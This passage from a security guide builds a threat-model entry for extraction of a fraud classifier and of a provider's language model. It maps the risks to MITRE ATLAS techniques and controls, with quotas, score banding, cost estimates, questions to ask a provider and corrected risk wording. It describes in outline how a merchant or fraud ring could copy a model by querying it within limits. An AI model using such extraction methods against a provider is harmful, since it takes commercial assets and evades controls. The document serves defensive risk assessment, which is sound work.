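The company then has to put a value on the loss. If 300 merchants each pay $500 a month, the classifier earns $1.8 million a year. The commercial director thinks a rival with a good copy could win over a tenth of the merchants, which would cost the company $180,000 a year. No public case shows how often anyone copies a small company's classifier, so any probability is a guess. If the company assumes 5% a year, the expected loss is $9,000.

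A guess like this is still useful if a wide range of guesses would lead to the same decision. Suppose the company returned only three bands (accept, review or block) instead of scores, and 20 merchants who set their own thresholds left as a result. That would cost $120,000 a year. Even if the chance of copying were 20% and the company counted three years of lost customers, the expected loss would be $108,000, so bands for everyone would cost more than they could save. Bands for new merchants during their first three months would cost much less, and would delay anyone who signs up only to copy the model.

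The company also limits each merchant to three times as many scored payments as it has completed sales. A merchant with 3,000 sales a month can score 9,000 payments a month. It would reach a total of 11,000 scores in its second month of receiving them, which is its fifth month as a customer. The entry has to make clear that the limit slows copying but does not prevent it.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
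| Model and owner | The fraud classifier, a small neural network. The company owns it and holds the weights. |
| ATLAS entries, release 2026.07 | Copying by a merchant: AML.T0040, AML.T0024.002, AML.T0048.004. Copying by a fraud ring at a merchant's checkout: AML.T0047, AML.T0005.001, AML.T0043.002, AML.T0015. |
| Controls the company operates | Business register check before issuing a key (AML.M0019, cited through the parent AML.T0024). Quota of three times completed sales (AML.M0004). Bands for the first three months, then scores to two decimal places (AML.M0002). Logs kept for a year, with a monthly comparison of scored payments and sales (AML.M0024). A contract term that forbids training on the scores and allows an audit. |
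| Controls the merchants operate | Limits on attempts per card and per device at the checkout. The contract requires these, but the company has checked them at only ten merchants. |
| Likelihood | Copying by a merchant: low, estimated at 5% a year without data. Copying by a fraud ring: unknown. |
| Impact | About $180,000 a year in lost customers if a rival sells a good copy. Fraud losses for merchants if a ring uses one, not yet estimated. |
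| Residual risk | An established merchant can still collect enough scores to copy the classifier within its quota, and its log may look normal. A fraud ring can learn from accepted and declined payments without an account. |
| Accepted by | The commercial director, 1 December 2026, for lost customers. Nobody has accepted the risk of fraud losses; the head of risk will estimate them by 15 January 2027. |
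| Review | When the company retrains the classifier as a different type of model or returns more detail, when a merchant exceeds its quota, when a rival's product repeats the classifier's mistakes, or by 1 June 2027. |

Part of this entry is deliberately unfinished, because an "unknown" with a named owner and a deadline is more useful than a "medium" that nobody can explain. Theft of the classifier's weight file needs its own entry.

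### Accepting, reducing, transferring or avoiding the risk

The same four choices are open in both cases, but they do not buy the same thing.

| Choice | Coding agent | Fraud classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Tolerate losses up to the spending limits, and a possible suspension | Tolerate that a patient merchant could copy the model |
| Reduce | Lower the caps, replace the key regularly, keep a second provider ready | Return less detail, tighten quotas, audit more merchants |
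| Transfer | Insure against charges on stolen credentials, or agree that the provider bears them after a report of theft | Make merchants liable for copying in the contract, or insure against the loss |
| Avoid | Run an open-weight model on the company's own machines, or do without the agent | Stop selling access |

For the agent, the company should reduce the cost with spending limits and accept the remaining risk. Insurance is hardly worth it for a loss of $3,500, and it would not restore a suspended account. A second provider would help more because the developers could keep working. Running an open-weight model would remove the need for an account and an API key, but the company would have to buy hardware and might get a weaker model.

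Transfer is more useful for the classifier, because the company can claim damages from a merchant under its contract. That would not help against a fraud ring, or a merchant that goes bankrupt. Avoidance would end the business the company is trying to protect, but it could be sensible for one part of the service. For example, the company might refuse access to merchants that also sell fraud detection. RAND, a US research institute, lists another partial measure in its tables of controls for AI products: replacing the deployed model with a less capable one. The company could give trial accounts last year's classifier.

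### What a client can ask its provider

SAFE-AI includes interview questions for security assessors, each with a model answer in which the organisation fills in the blanks. To the question about controls against cost harvesting, the model answer amounts to "[XYZ controls] have been employed". A provider could complete that sentence truthfully without giving any idea of whether the controls work. A client will learn more from questions about limits, times and money:

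- Can the company set its own spending limit, and will it get an alert before reaching it?
- How quickly can the provider cancel a stolen key, and who pays for requests made after the company reports the theft?
- Does the provider give a warning before suspending an account, and how long does an appeal take?
- Which records of the company's own requests can the provider supply for an investigation, and for how long does it keep them?
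- Will the provider tell the company if its key appears in an extraction campaign?
- How many accounts did the provider close for extraction in the past year?

The question about records is based on a SAFE-AI question about whether an investigator could reconstruct an incident from the logs. The question about a compromised key fits the NIST control on notification agreements (SR-8), which is in all three baselines.

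A client cannot reasonably expect the provider to disclose its detection thresholds, which would be just as useful to someone trying to copy the model. Nor can it expect details of other clients or a promise that nobody will ever copy the model. A small client may get only the standard terms and a link to a help page. It should then record those terms, with the date, and write "unknown" beside any question they don't answer.

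### Common errors and better wording

| Faulty wording | Corrected wording |
|---|---|
| "The agent runs in a sandbox, so model extraction is mitigated." | "The sandbox protects our files and API key. It does not stop anyone from copying the provider's model through permitted queries." |
| "ATLAS maps query limits to AML.T0024.002, so our rate limit controls this risk." | "Our quota delays copying. A merchant with 3,000 sales a month can still collect 11,000 scores in two months." |
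| "The weights are encrypted, so nobody can extract the model." | "Encryption protects the stored weight file. A customer can still train a copy on the classifier's scores." |
| "Extraction of the language model is out of scope." | "The provider owns this risk. The head of engineering owns our exposure to key theft, cost and suspension." |

The error about the sandbox is easy to make because sandboxing does mitigate some attacks. MITRE covers it under Segmentation of AI Agent Components (AML.M0032), which is linked to seven techniques and sub-techniques. These include harvesting credentials through an agent's tools (AML.T0098), but not Extract AI Model. SAFE-AI can also mislead readers because it lists process isolation (SC-39) in its row on model exposure. That control applies to the system that runs the model, where it may help the provider prevent weight theft, and not to a customer's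 container around a coding agent.

Mapping a control to a threat gives a reason to consider the control, but sources can map the same control to different threats. MITRE links query limits to Extract AI Model. RAND also recommends limiting requests, but maps the measure to denial of service and excessive use of resources, not to model theft. Both mappings are defensible, because a limit can stop a flood of requests but only delay someone copying the model.

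"Out of scope" can fairly describe work that the company will not do, but readers often take it to mean that someone else is dealing with the risk. If the author cannot name that person or organisation, the risk belongs in the threat model with the "owner" field left blank, where somebody will notice the gap.

### Extraction under OWASP and NIST headings

A reviewer who works from OWASP's list may look for extraction under Unbounded Consumption. That heading suits the coding agent fairly well, since cost is among the company's main worries there. It suits the classifier badly, because a merchant can copy the classifier with a modest number of queries and pay for all of them.

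NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, AI 100-2, classes model extraction as a privacy attack. A company that sorts its risks by this taxonomy might therefore assign extraction to its data protection officer, even though extraction often involves no personal data. The company stands to lose something commercially valuable, so the threat model entry needs an owner on the business side, with the privacy team responsible for attacks that recover training data.

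A line of cross-references in each entry solves most of this: "OWASP LLM10:2025, Unbounded Consumption; NIST AI 100-2, model extraction". The OWASP reference needs the year because LLM10 was Model Theft in the older list, which the RAND tables still use. Without the year, one reviewer could look up advice on protecting weights and another advice on rate limits.
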